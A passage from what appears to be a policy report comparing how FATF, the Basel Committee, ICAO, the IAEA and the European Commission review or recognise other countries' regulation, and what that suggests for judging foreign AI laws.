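At least 27 weeks pass between the visit and the decision. The country comments on two drafts, and three outside reviewers check the second but cannot change it. The draft then goes to the plenary, the meeting of all FATF members, which spends three to four hours on a short list of contested points and can change the report by consensus. The published report belongs to FATF as a whole, whereas at Basel it belongs to the experts who wrote it.

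Assessors visited Singapore in July 2025, and the FATF plenary adopted their report in February 2026 (FATF, 2026). *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (FATF, 2026) came out on 6 May, when its evidence was almost ten months old. The country got seven "substantial" grades, four "moderate" ones and no "high" one (FATF, 2026). The "moderate" grades were for making company ownership transparent, prosecuting money laundering, blocking funds for terrorists, and blocking funds for weapons of mass destruction.

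FATF began the current round in 2024 and made reviews more frequent and follow-up stricter. Earlier rounds took ten years on average, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*, and this one should take six. FATF now decides the order of reviews by the time since a country's last one, its risks and the size of its economy and financial sector. Countries then have three years to fix the deficiencies assessors found (FATF, 2022). If they fail, they automatically face further measures, which can include public criticism.

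To save time, assessors no longer re-examine everything. FATF's *MER Singapore 2026* (2026) re-examines technical compliance only where the country's laws or FATF's own standards have changed since the last review. Follow-up used to concentrate on laws and now also covers effectiveness, FATF's president said in ACAMS's *FATF's new president discusses priorities, next round of evaluations*. FATF has also merged some grades. In the previous round, it graded supervisors separately from the firms they supervise. It now gives a single grade for both, so readers have to check the report's text to find out which of the two is the problem.

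### The gap between having laws and using them

Countries do much better at passing laws against money laundering than at making them work. In a stocktake of the previous round of reviews, FATF (2022) found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily implemented its 40 recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but only 10 percent had effective supervision. Of the 120 jurisdictions with completed reviews, 97 percent received low or moderate grades for how well private firms prevented money laundering.

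Company ownership allows the fairest comparison between laws and their application, because both grades concern the same subject. Of the jurisdictions, 52 percent had adequate laws against secret ownership, but only 9 percent were substantially effective at applying them. A reviewer who read only the laws would therefore have passed roughly six jurisdictions for every one that applied them effectively.

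More recent figures show a similar pattern, although they do not measure the same things. By 2024, 80 percent of jurisdictions had the required laws and institutions, according to FATF's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2025). A year later, technical compliance was above 75 percent in all major areas, according to NGM's *About the FATF*, a summary of the next annual report. But FATF reported in 2025 that 69 percent of assessed jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people who finance terrorism.

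Part of the gap comes from how FATF compiles the grades. In its 2022 stocktake, FATF updated the technical grades of countries that had improved their laws since their review, but used the original effectiveness grades. A country reviewed in 2015 could therefore be graded on its 2021 laws and its 2015 results. These updates mostly raise grades. Among the members of MONEYVAL, FATF's partner body in Europe, there were 193 upgrades in technical compliance and nine downgrades, according to the Council of Europe's *Progress in measures to combat money laundering, but shortcomings remain*.

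Governments also often scored poorly on understanding their risks because they had only just written their policies and had not had time to carry them out. The real gap is probably smaller than the headline numbers suggest, but timing alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 52 against 9 percent. A stricter pass mark for effectiveness can't easily explain it either. A country passes on effectiveness with "substantial", which leaves room for moderate improvements, while "largely compliant", the pass mark for laws, allows only minor shortcomings.

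In early 2027, New York's and Illinois's AI laws will be only a few weeks old, so a reviewer would have very little evidence of how well they work. Under FATF's burden of proof, both states would get low effectiveness grades because their laws were new. The Basel Committee's label "to be determined" would be fairer until the authorities have had a few years to build a record.

### Reviews of aviation and nuclear regulators

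ICAO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, both review regulators, but in very different ways.

ICAO's auditors ask each country's aviation authority a fixed set of questions about its laws, staff, technical guidance, licensing, inspections and handling of safety problems. They mark each answer satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the country's score is the percentage marked satisfactory. Two teams of auditors with the same files should reach similar scores, and other governments can compare countries quickly. But the percentage treats all questions as equally important, so an authority that lacks a manual could lose as many points as one that does not inspect its airlines.

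The IAEA reviews a country's nuclear regulator only if the government invites it. The government first assesses itself against the agency's safety standards, and then a team of mostly foreign regulators visits. Their report lists recommendations, suggestions and good practices, but gives no grade. Without a grade to defend, officials have less reason to hide problems, so this method is good for finding out what to improve. It is a poor basis for an equivalence decision, because a government with a weak regulator need not invite a review, and outsiders cannot easily tell from a list of recommendations whether a regulator is good enough.

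### Should stricter rules make up for gaps?

American banks want the Basel Committee to move away from judging only the text of rules. Writing for their lobby group, the American Bankers Association, Carney (2025) argued in *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP* that the RCAP marks the United States down for departing from the Basel wording even where American rules require more capital.

His main example is securitisations, which are bundles of loans that banks divide into slices with different levels of risk. The Basel method used credit ratings, but after the financial crisis Congress barred regulators from relying on them, so the regulators adopted their own formula. They found that it required more capital on average, but Basel assessors still criticised it in 2014.

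Part of this complaint is fair. Carney also mentions the American output floor, which is set at 100% of the result of the standard formulas. The floor limits the problem that the Basel Committee measured in 2013, but it cannot make up for deviations elsewhere in the American rules.

The securitisation example is weaker. A formula that is stricter on average can still be more lenient for some slices, and banks have a reason to buy those. A reviewer would need to know what banks bought after the rule changed, and cannot learn that from an average based on earlier holdings.

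Credit could also outlast the requirements it was given for. Carney wants American regulators to remove many of the extra requirements for which he seeks recognition, and he concedes that the RCAP would need much less reform if they did. If the Basel Committee had raised the American grade in 2025 because of those requirements, and regulators had then repealed them, the higher grade could have stood until the next full review in 2029. Carney is also asking for less than outcome grading. Assessors could give credit for the amount of capital a country requires, which is still a feature of its rules, without finding out whether any bank had become safer.

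Critics say that grading real outcomes is slower, costlier and easier to contest. They are only partly right about speed. A FATF review takes about 14 months from the country's first submission to the plenary, only a little longer than a Basel review, and FATF plans to return to each country much sooner than Basel assessors will return to American capital rules. The longer delay comes before the review, because a new law needs time to produce results.

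The time and expertise that reviews require are a more serious constraint. FATF's plenary normally considers two or three reports per meeting. In 2026 it adopted three in February, on Austria, Italy and Singapore, and two in June, on Canada and Türkiye (FATF, 2026). With three meetings a year, it can finish 36 to 54 reports in a six-year round. That is about enough for its 40 members, two of which are regional organisations, and nine regional bodies have to organise the reviews of most other countries. An AI review would start with far fewer jurisdictions, but its assessors would need to understand AI models as well as the law.

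The strongest objection to grading outcomes is that the grades are easier to dispute than grades for a law's text. Two reviewers who read the same statute will usually agree on whether it requires an audit, but they may disagree about whether the police are doing well if they have only prosecution statistics to go on. A government with a bad grade can also always offer another explanation for the numbers. A grade for the text is therefore more likely to pass the first half of the credibility test.

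But a grade that reviewers can reproduce is of little use if it covers the wrong thing, as the ownership figures show. Reviewers can avoid choosing between technical and effectiveness grades by publishing both. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* lists both for each country, so a government that trusts only the legal comparison can use the technical grades and ignore the rest. If reviewers of AI laws combined the two into one grade, as the bankers' proposal would in effect do, a good record could hide a missing rule until the record got worse.

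### Choosing a kind of review

The right method depends on what the reviewers need to certify and on how much access governments and firms will give them.

| Kind of review | Data | Access | Time | What it can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of texts (Basel's country reviews) | Laws and binding guidance; figures from a sample of firms to measure gaps | Talks with officials, online if necessary | About a year | The rules match the standard on a given date |
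| Fixed questions to the supervisor (ICAO) | Laws, staffing, licensing and inspection records | The authority's files and staff | A visit, with updates between visits | The authority has the means to supervise and uses its procedures |
| Invited review of the supervisor (IAEA) | The government's self-assessment and the regulator's records | Whatever the host agrees to show | Months of preparation and a visit | Which parts of the regulator's work need improvement, without a ranking |
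| Graded effectiveness (FATF) | Case files, statistics, risk assessments and reports from other countries | About three weeks in the country, including private meetings with firms | About 14 months, after the law has been in force for some years | In the assessors' judgment, the authorities achieve specific results |
| Common test of firms (Basel's 2013 studies) | Each firm's results on the same cases | Cooperation from firms | Repeated as firms change their methods | Firms under similar rules reach similar results, whether or not these are correct |

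## How to decide that another country's rules are equivalent

An equivalence decision, unlike these reviews, changes what a company has to do, because it lets compliance with foreign rules count as compliance at home. One jurisdiction decides alone, and it compares the foreign rules with its own law instead of an international standard.

The standard chosen for comparison can produce odd results. In December 2014, the European Commission adopted its first list of countries whose bank regulation it considered equivalent to the EU's. The list included the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, according to the EU's banking authority (EBA, 2025). That same month, Basel assessors graded the EU's capital rules below America's. The Commission only had to decide whether American rules were as good as the EU's, which was not a demanding standard by the Basel assessors' grading.

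### The EU procedure for financial services

The European Commission can declare a foreign regime equivalent only where a specific EU law gives it the power to do so. In 2019 it counted 17 such laws, not all of which it had used. Each law sets out what the Commission must assess and who benefits. Some let firms from equivalent countries serve European clients without opening a branch. Equivalence under the bank capital law mainly benefits European banks, which can hold less capital against their exposures in equivalent countries. The Commission can therefore come under pressure from European industry to declare a regime equivalent.

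It then usually asks for technical advice from one of three EU authorities: the EBA for banks, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for markets, or a third body for insurance and pensions. According to the European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why*, the assessment has to show that the foreign rules

- are legally binding,
- come with effective supervision, and
- achieve the same results as the corresponding EU rules.

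These criteria resemble the ones in peer reviews, but the Commission's decisions must also protect fair competition and fit the EU's external policy, for example on sanctions. Peer reviewers should not consider these matters. The Commission could in principle turn down a country that meets all three criteria.

The advice does not bind the Commission, which drafts the decision itself. For clearing houses and trading venues, officials from the member states then vote on the draft. The Commission can grant equivalence in full or in part, indefinitely or for a fixed period, and with or without conditions. In January 2025, for instance, it recognised the United Kingdom's rules on clearing houses for a limited time, and in December 2025 it published a renewal of "provisional" equivalence for the insurance rules of Brazil, Japan and Mexico. A time limit forces the Commission to reconsider its decision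 and gives it bargaining power, as it has with Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

Countries receive equivalence decisions one law at a time. By 2019 the European Commission had made over 280 of them for more than 30 countries, according to its *Commission sets out its equivalence policy with non-EU countries*. That is roughly nine per country. In banking, the original list of 17 jurisdictions had grown to 26 by December 2025.

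After the decision, the Commission and the EU authorities are supposed to keep monitoring the country's rules. The Commission can reassess a country at any time and repeal the decision if the rules no longer measure up. How well this works depends on the information they have, which in banking is limited. The EBA's first monitoring round, in 2021, covered only some jurisdictions. Its second, in 2024 and 2025, was the first to cover all of them, ten years after the first list of equivalent countries. The EBA sent each jurisdiction a questionnaire about material changes to its rules and supervision, and relied mainly on the answers, supplemented by public sources and its own data. It made no visits and did not independently verify how foreign supervisors enforce their rules.

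A questionnaire that the supervisor fills in is a poor test of effective supervision, which is one of the Commission's three criteria. The EBA shared its findings in confidence, and only with EU institutions. Foreign officials may answer more candidly that way, but nobody outside can repeat the analysis or notice if the Commission ignores it. Basel assessors also question the officials, and they publish the result.

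### The dispute over clearing houses

The longest argument over equivalence between the EU and the United States was about how much money clearing houses should hold. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a futures contract or similar product, so that each is protected if the other fails to pay. Its members are mostly large banks, which trade for themselves and for customers. To protect itself, the clearing house collects a deposit called initial margin. If a member defaults, the margin should cover any losses until the clearing house has sold or transferred the member's positions.

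The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) required enough margin on futures to cover one day of losses, while the EU required enough for two days. The EU was stricter on this measure, but the CFTC also required clearing houses to collect margin on customers' positions gross, meaning for each customer separately. EU law did not, and European clearing houses typically collected it net, after offsetting different customers' positions against each other.

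Suppose one customer of a bank has bought 100 futures contracts, another has sold 80, and the bank itself holds 20. One day's margin is $1,000 per contract. If price movements on different days are independent, possible losses grow with the square root of time, so two days' margin is about 1.4 times as much, or $1,400 per contract.

| | American rule | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Margin the clearing house holds for the two customers | 180 × $1,000 = $180,000 | 20 × $1,400 = $28,000 |
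| Margin the clearing house holds for the bank's own contracts | 20 × $1,000 = $20,000 | 20 × $1,400 = $28,000 |
| Margin the first customer pays to the bank | 100 × $1,000 = $100,000 | 100 × $1,400 = $140,000 |

The American clearing house holds over six times as much money for the customers' trades as the European one, which holds more for the bank's own trades. The European customers also pay more than the American ones, but most of their money stays at the bank, whose failure the clearing house has to guard against.

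Each side could therefore call its own system safer and cite figures to support the claim. The CFTC calculated that, across customer accounts, one-day gross margin came to more than two and a half times two-day net margin, as Global Custodian reported. Timothy Massad, then the CFTC's chairman, told the European Parliament that Europe had far more to gain from collecting gross margin from all customers than from a longer margin period for banks' own trades, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Chair Massad Testifies before European Parliament in Brussels on Futures Margin*. ESMA concluded that clients of European clearing houses had to post more margin than clients of American ones, according to A&O Shearman's *One Day Margin Period of Risk*, and worried that business would move to where margin was lower.

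ESMA delivered its advice on the American rules in September 2013. In June 2014 the European Commission announced that it was ready to grant equivalence to clearing houses in five countries, but not the United States. Massad (2015), in *Remarks of Chairman Timothy G. Massad before the FIA International Derivatives Conference*, recalled learning this at a meeting of regulators a couple of days after taking office. By the time of that speech, a year later, the two sides had agreed to settle the margin question with data, by working out which analysis would show whether the differences mattered.

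They also had practical reasons to finish. Without a decision, European banks that used American clearing houses would eventually face higher capital charges, which the Commission kept postponing. From 21 June 2016, EU law would require firms to clear some interest-rate contracts, and many wanted to do so in America.

The two sides announced a settlement in February 2016, after what the EU's financial services commissioner called "more than three years of discussion", according to the CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016). The Commission adopted its decision a month later. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/377* (2016) treats the American regime as equivalent for any clearing house whose own rulebook meets three conditions:

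1. It must collect two days' margin on its members' own positions in exchange-traded contracts.
2. It must limit the tendency of margin to fall in calm markets and jump in a crisis, when members can least afford to pay more. It can do so, for example, by adding a buffer of 25 percent that it may use up when requirements rise sharply.
3. It must hold enough money in advance to survive the default of the two members to which it has the largest exposures. The CFTC already required this of some clearing houses, but not all.

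The Commission attached the conditions to the clearing houses' internal rules, so the United States did not have to change its law. Those rules bind a clearing house once the CFTC approves them. ESMA checks each clearing house that applies for recognition and can withdraw recognition if it no longer meets the conditions. A similar approach might work for AI. If a country's law had a gap, a foreign government could accept the companies that close the gap in their own safety frameworks, as long as that country's law made those frameworks binding.

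The Commission accepted one day's margin on customer accounts instead of two, because it judged that gross collection made up for the shorter period. Basel assessors would not have allowed that offset. The Commission gave credit only where the stricter rule protected against the same loss as the weaker one. Gross margin on customers' trades did nothing to cover a bank's trades with its own money, so the Commission required two days' margin on those. This is a more careful kind of offsetting than American banks have asked the Basel Committee to adopt.

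On the European side, ESMA consulted on letting European clearing houses use the American model for customers. Massad (2016), in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Common Approach for Transatlantic CCPs*, attributed the consultation to the joint analysis, which had shown that American requirements typically left more customer margin at the clearing house. The CFTC offered "substituted compliance", its name for equivalence, under which European clearing houses could meet many American requirements by following EU ones.

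Part of the settlement did not follow from the data. Its conditions do not apply to certain American agricultural contracts. The Commission's legal reason was that these markets mostly serve domestic businesses and pose negligible risk to Europe. The joint announcement also cited their importance to "US farmers and ranchers", but the eligible products include cocoa and coffee, which American farmers hardly grow. Although the risk to Europe may well be negligible, the exemption looks like a concession made to reach a deal.

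Another requirement has little to do with safety. Under the EU's law on clearing houses, a country's rules can be equivalent only if that country has an effective system for recognising foreign clearing houses. A country with very safe clearing houses could therefore fail because it kept European ones out.

J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, thought the dispute should have been avoided. In his *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo on European Union Determination* (2016), he blamed the CFTC's earlier leadership for imposing its trading rules abroad, and both sides for comparing texts line by line instead of looking at results. He was right that comparing "one day" with "two days" would have given the wrong answer for customers. But looking only at total margin would also have been wrong, because the American surplus on customer accounts would have hidden the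 shortfall on members' own accounts. The negotiators had to know which losses each rule covered before they could usefully compare the numbers.

The settlement covered only the CFTC's half of American regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees clearing houses for shares and related contracts, and the European Commission issued the equivalence decision for them almost five years later, in January 2021 (*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/85*, 2021). In AI, a foreign government would need a separate decision for each US state that has its own law.

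### Data protection and the courts

Decisions about personal data attract more public attention and more lawsuits than equivalence decisions about clearing houses. EU law generally restricts the transfer of Europeans' personal data abroad unless the Commission has adopted an adequacy decision for the country concerned. The Commission has adopted three for the United States, and the EU's highest court has struck down the first two.

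The first arrangement, Safe Harbour, dated from 2000. American companies could join by promising to follow a list of privacy principles, and by September 2013 there were 3,246 of them. That summer Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much data American agencies collected from internet companies. The Commission investigated and concluded in November 2013 that Safe Harbour could not continue in its current form, but that revoking it would harm member companies in Europe and America. *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union judgment that ended the scheme, includes both conclusions. The Commission chose to negotiate, and Safe Harbour was still in force nearly two years later.

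By then Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, had complained to the Irish data protection authority, which supervises Facebook's European subsidiary. The authority refused to investigate because the Commission had already found American protection adequate. Schrems went to court, and the Irish judges referred the case to the Court of Justice.

In October 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the European Commission should have established whether American law protected people's rights to a degree "essentially equivalent" to EU law. The Commission had examined only the Safe Harbour principles. According to the Court's summary of the ruling, *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), those principles bound the companies that joined but not the American government, and national security requirements overrode them. Europeans also had no legal means of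 seeing or correcting the data American agencies held about them. The Court added that national authorities must remain free to examine complaints even when the Commission has approved a country, although only the Court can annul the approval.

A country can use different means from the EU's and still offer "essentially equivalent" protection. The reviewer has to look at the scheme itself and everything else that affects the protection, including the powers of the state. Someone who compared AI regimes in this way would have to check both a company's published commitments and the other laws that could override them.

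The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, with an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled that decision too in July 2020, in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland and Maximillian Schrems*. It found that the surveillance programmes still went beyond what was strictly necessary, that Europeans still had no rights they could enforce against the American authorities in court, and that nothing gave the ombudsperson power to issue binding orders to the intelligence services. Companies could keep using standard contracts approved by the Commission, but only where those contracts gave real protection.

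The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, has been in force since July 2023 and has more than 3,700 participating organisations. Complaints about surveillance now go to a Data Protection Review Court, which the American government created by executive order. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the arrangement and lost in September 2025. His appeal was still pending in November 2026. He argues, among other things, that the review court is not independent and that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P*, 2025).

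In June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. This created a new problem for the framework, because the FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make under it and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and called for the decision's orderly withdrawal. In July the board of European data protection authorities asked the Commission to review the arrangement.

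American and EU officials see no need for alarm. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports on a conference in November 2026 where the American official in charge of the framework said that the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments and was still obliged to. A Commission official said there that the ruling mostly concerned the commercial side of the arrangement and not government access to data. The Commission described the matter as under "ongoing assessment". Counting references is a crude way to measure how much a decision depends on an agency. Still, the American reply does not answer the critics' objection that the president could now stop the FTC from acting, which could be true even if the FTC is acting normally today.

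When the General Court rejected Latombe's case, it noted that the Commission may suspend, amend or repeal its decision if American law changes (Engadget, *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data*). But getting the Commission to do so is difficult. In 2013 it documented the defects of Safe Harbour and still had strong commercial and diplomatic reasons to keep the arrangement going. The judges had no trade relationship to protect and could end it, so a court can correct a decision that officials had political reasons to grant.

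Court challenges are a slow remedy. Safe Harbour lasted 15 years and Privacy Shield four, and after each defeat the Commission approved a successor. A challenge also needs someone with a right to assert. Schrems could complain about his own data, but it's hard to think of a citizen who could do the same if the Commission were too generous about clearing houses, and nobody can sue as the victim of an AI accident that hasn't happened yet. If governments wanted courts to check equivalence decisions on AI, they would probably have to specify in law who may sue.

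### Recognising tests and certificates

Governments can accept each other's tests without judging whether each other's laws are good enough. Suppose two countries have different safety rules for radios. Under a traditional mutual recognition agreement, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a radio against the importing country's rules, and the importing country accepts the certificate. The two countries still have to trust each other to approve only competent laboratories.

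Even trusting another country's inspections takes work. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but only began doing so in 2017, after revising the agreement. The American medicines regulator assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately and recognised the last one in 2019.

The idea is attractive for AI because companies face a growing number of rules and standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that firms do not know which outside assessors to hire to check their compliance, and makes certification and assurance "the unifying layer" of its plan for international standard-setters. For the most advanced models, though, there is not yet much to recognise. A radio can be tested against its frequency limits, but there is no agreed test that a model must pass to count as safe. The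 AI Act also does not require developers of general-purpose models to get a certificate from an outside body. The audit reports that Illinois will require may be the first documents of this kind that another government could accept.

The AI Act also has no equivalence route for general-purpose models. It does not empower the Commission to declare that a foreign law on such models achieves the same results, and the EU procedure cannot start without that power. A developer in California must meet the European duties itself and must generally appoint a representative in the EU. It can reuse documents it wrote for California, but the AI Office will judge them as evidence about that company. The EU would have to amend the Act to accept California's or Illinois's regime as a whole.

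### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have relied on one another more than almost any other regulators. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies it, and other countries usually validate the certificate after a much shorter review. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept most of each other's findings. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated the certificate the same month.

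The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor, even though the aircraft had two. Boeing had made it much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know by how much. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

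A peer review of American aviation law would probably not have prevented this. The FAA was the most respected regulator in its field, and its rules were much like Europe's, but it failed to properly supervise one feature of one aircraft. Other authorities relied on its work and so repeated its mistake, and airlines around the world were flying the aircraft when the first one crashed.

After the second crash, the other regulators stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft within a day and the EU did so the next day, but the FAA did not do so until 13 March. In October 2019, a panel that included experts from nine foreign aviation authorities reported that the certification documents given to the FAA contained no assessment of the software as a complete system. EASA then reviewed the redesigned aircraft itself, looked beyond MCAS to other parts of the flight controls, and sent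 its own pilots on test flights. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. EASA waited until January 2021 and added requirements, including a procedure for crews to silence a false stall warning. Its director said it would examine American designs more closely in future.

Closer examination might not have caught the problem in 2017, because foreign engineers would have read the same incomplete documents as the FAA. Full duplicate reviews of every aircraft would also be slow and expensive. EASA has kept the agreement and still accepts the FAA's findings on most of an aircraft, while focusing its own review on what is new or critical to safety.

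AI regulators could divide the work in a similar way. The EU might accept an American authority's checks on whether a developer has published its safety framework and reported its incidents on time, but still test a new model's most dangerous capabilities itself.

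## What a bad result costs, and how countries and firms game the test

A country can lose money or standing after a bad result in one of these reviews, which is why the reviews lead countries to change their laws. The threat of that loss also gives governments and firms an incentive to seek a good result without earning it, and a larger penalty makes that incentive stronger. Economists have studied FATF's public lists more closely than any other penalty of this kind.

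### The cost of being on the grey list

FATF keeps two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. The blacklist is for countries that are not working with FATF to fix them, and FATF calls on other governments to take countermeasures against those countries. In early 2021 the blacklist held only Iran and North Korea. The grey list, which then held 19 countries, is for those that have agreed to fix their problems, and it imposes no formal restrictions. But foreign banks can be penalized for handling dirty money. Many run automated systems that rate countries by risk, and a new listing can trigger extra checks or lead a bank to drop customers there.

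Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6 percent of GDP when FATF gray-lists a country (95 percent confidence interval: 4.6 to 10.5 percent). They measured inflows as a share of the same quarter's GDP, so a country that produces $100 billion a year would lose about $1.9 billion in inflows a quarter.

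The estimate comes from 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which FATF listed. Kida and Paetzold compared each country's capital inflows around its listing with its inflows at other times. To separate the effect of the listing from other influences, they started with 2,842 candidate variables, built from data such as American interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings. They then used a statistical procedure to keep those that helped predict either capital inflows or a listing, because leaving out a variable that affects both would make the listing look more harmful than it is.

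This method can account only for measured factors. Kida and Paetzold also used domestic variables from a year earlier, to avoid counting consequences of a listing among its causes. If a political crisis broke out a few months before a FATF listing and drove capital away, the estimate would therefore include that loss in the listing's effect.

The result also depends on how many quarters around the announcement count as the listing.

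| Quarters counted | Estimated fall in inflows (percent of GDP) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.8 | 1.5 to 8.1 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.6 to 9.0 |
| 7 (the main estimate) | 7.6 | 4.6 to 10.5 |
| 9 | 8.2 | 5.2 to 11.2 |

The effect grew when quarters further from the announcement were added, which suggests that inflows were at least as weak in those quarters. If investors had reacted only to the announcement, the added quarters should have diluted the effect. Investors may have seen the listing coming or reacted late. Kida and Paetzold also accept that wider trouble in the country could explain the result.

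Earlier researchers mostly found smaller effects. According to Kida and Paetzold, Kudrle (2009) found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens, and Balakina and colleagues (2016) found no consistent effect on bank flows in 126 countries. But Collin and colleagues (2016), using monthly data on payments between banks, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from the rest of the world.

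In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate the fall in inflows at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. In the example above, that would be $325 million to $650 million a quarter. Their data cover 86 countries, 45 of them listed, and run to 2024. They also compared the trend in inflows just before FATF published its list with the trend just after, and found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at publication. A slow economic decline would not produce such a drop, although another event in the same quarter could.

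The smaller estimates deserve more weight because they rest on more listings and a sharper test of timing. Measuring the change at publication leaves out anything banks did in anticipation, so it probably understates the full effect. It is also unclear how long the damage lasts, because two findings are hard to reconcile. Kida and Paetzold's charts show inflows recovering within a few quarters of a listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after FATF took them off the list, perhaps because banks that have cut a relationship are slow to rebuild it.

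Neither study tests whether governments reformed because they lost capital, which is what a designer of reviews would most like to know. A fall in recorded inflows also does not mean that there is less dirty money, because some of it may move to informal channels that the statistics miss. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results concern pressure on countries, not whether crime fell.

They also found that the losses fell mainly on emerging and developing economies and on countries that are more open to trade and capital. A rich country with a large financial centre has less to fear from the same listing. This is discouraging for AI, because most developers of the most capable models are in the United States and China, which could withstand a bad grade more easily than almost any other country.

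### What a low Basel grade costs

The Basel Committee has no grey list, and banks don't cut off a country because its capital rules are graded "largely compliant". A low grade mostly damages a country's reputation. Nicolas Véron, an economist, argued in Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014) that it also reduces a country's influence. He quoted a senior policymaker's phrase, "compliance is influence", meaning that a government that faithfully applies the agreed standards has more say when its peers write the next ones. The EU had this authority after it quickly adopted the previous Basel rules, and it had criticised the United States for delay. It lost that advantage when it received the lowest grade of any major banking jurisdiction.

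This is plausible, but it rests on the experience of insiders, and nobody has measured how much influence a grade is worth. The EU kept an exemption for certain derivatives trades even though assessors gave their lowest grade to the component that included it. Basel rules require banks to hold capital against the risk that the other party to such a trade becomes less creditworthy, but EU law exempted trades with many companies and public bodies. The exemption was still in place after 2020, when supervisors reviewed how banks handled the excluded risk on trades with companies outside the EU, as described in the EBA's *Competent authorities have made progress in their approaches to the supervision*.

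Most other members did change their rules. According to the Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020), assessors found more than 1,200 deviations in their reviews of capital rules, and governments corrected most of them before the reviews ended. There were 19 of these reviews, counting the EU once, so assessors found an average of more than 60 deviations per review. They also found more than 200 deviations in reviews of the liquidity coverage ratio, which measures whether a bank has enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals, and governments corrected the vast majority.

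These counts have no comparison group. Every member had already promised to adopt the standards, and some would have found and fixed their own mistakes without foreign assessors. But so many fixes came within a few months of the assessors' questions that the reviews probably prompted many of them.

It is harder to tell how much the corrections mattered. The count gives a missing sentence about record-keeping the same weight as an exemption for a whole class of trades. The programme corrected a great many rules, but it had the least success in the EU and the United States, which both kept deviations serious enough to lower their grades. By Bruegel's count, they were home to 22 of the 30 banks that regulators then considered most important to the world's financial system.

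### Corrections on the last day

A government can improve its result by correcting its rules before the review's cut-off date, after which changes no longer count. China's banking regulator brought new capital rules into force on 1 January 2013, and the review began that month. On 19 July, the cut-off date, the regulator issued four notices that corrected about 90 of the problems assessors had identified. The assessors graded China's rules "compliant" overall, and the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013) reports that the notices improved the outcome.

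Much of the repair was done through questions and answers in a notice on "policy clarification". For example, Chinese rules had not set conditions for when a bank may offset what it owes a trading partner against what the partner owes it. A bank could have reported the smaller net amount even where a court would not have allowed the offset. The notice added those conditions.

The evidence does not show that China acted in bad faith, though a government that wanted only a good grade might do the same thing. The regulator consulted banks before it issued the notices, and the assessors found that the notices were legally binding. The regulator also left some problems unfixed and accepted a lower grade on two components.

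The assessors had discussed the notices with the regulator during their visit to Beijing, and the regulator amended the notices as a result. This improved the rules, but it also meant that the assessors graded text they had helped to shape, which gave them some reason to grade it favorably. Basel's separate Review Team is a useful check on this.

An overall grade given after the corrections also doesn't show how much had to be corrected. A government that copied the standard carefully from the start would get the same "compliant" grade as one that made 90 changes on the last day. The China report does list every corrected deviation, in an annex of more than 20 pages.

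### Rules that exist only on paper

A government can also pass the required law and then decline to enforce it. The political scientist Andrew Walter called this "mock compliance" in *Governing Finance* (2008), which examined Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. The International Monetary Fund and Western governments pressed these countries to adopt international standards on bank supervision, accounting and corporate governance. The countries adopted many of the standards on paper, but banks and companies often carried on much as before.

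Walter's explanation is that passing a law is politically easy and foreigners notice it at once, while enforcing it may hurt powerful firms at home and is hard for foreigners to verify. For example, a regulator might adopt the international definition of a bad loan but let banks keep classifying loans to struggling companies as good. Assessors who compare the rulebook with the standard would find that they match, even though the banks' reported capital is still too high.

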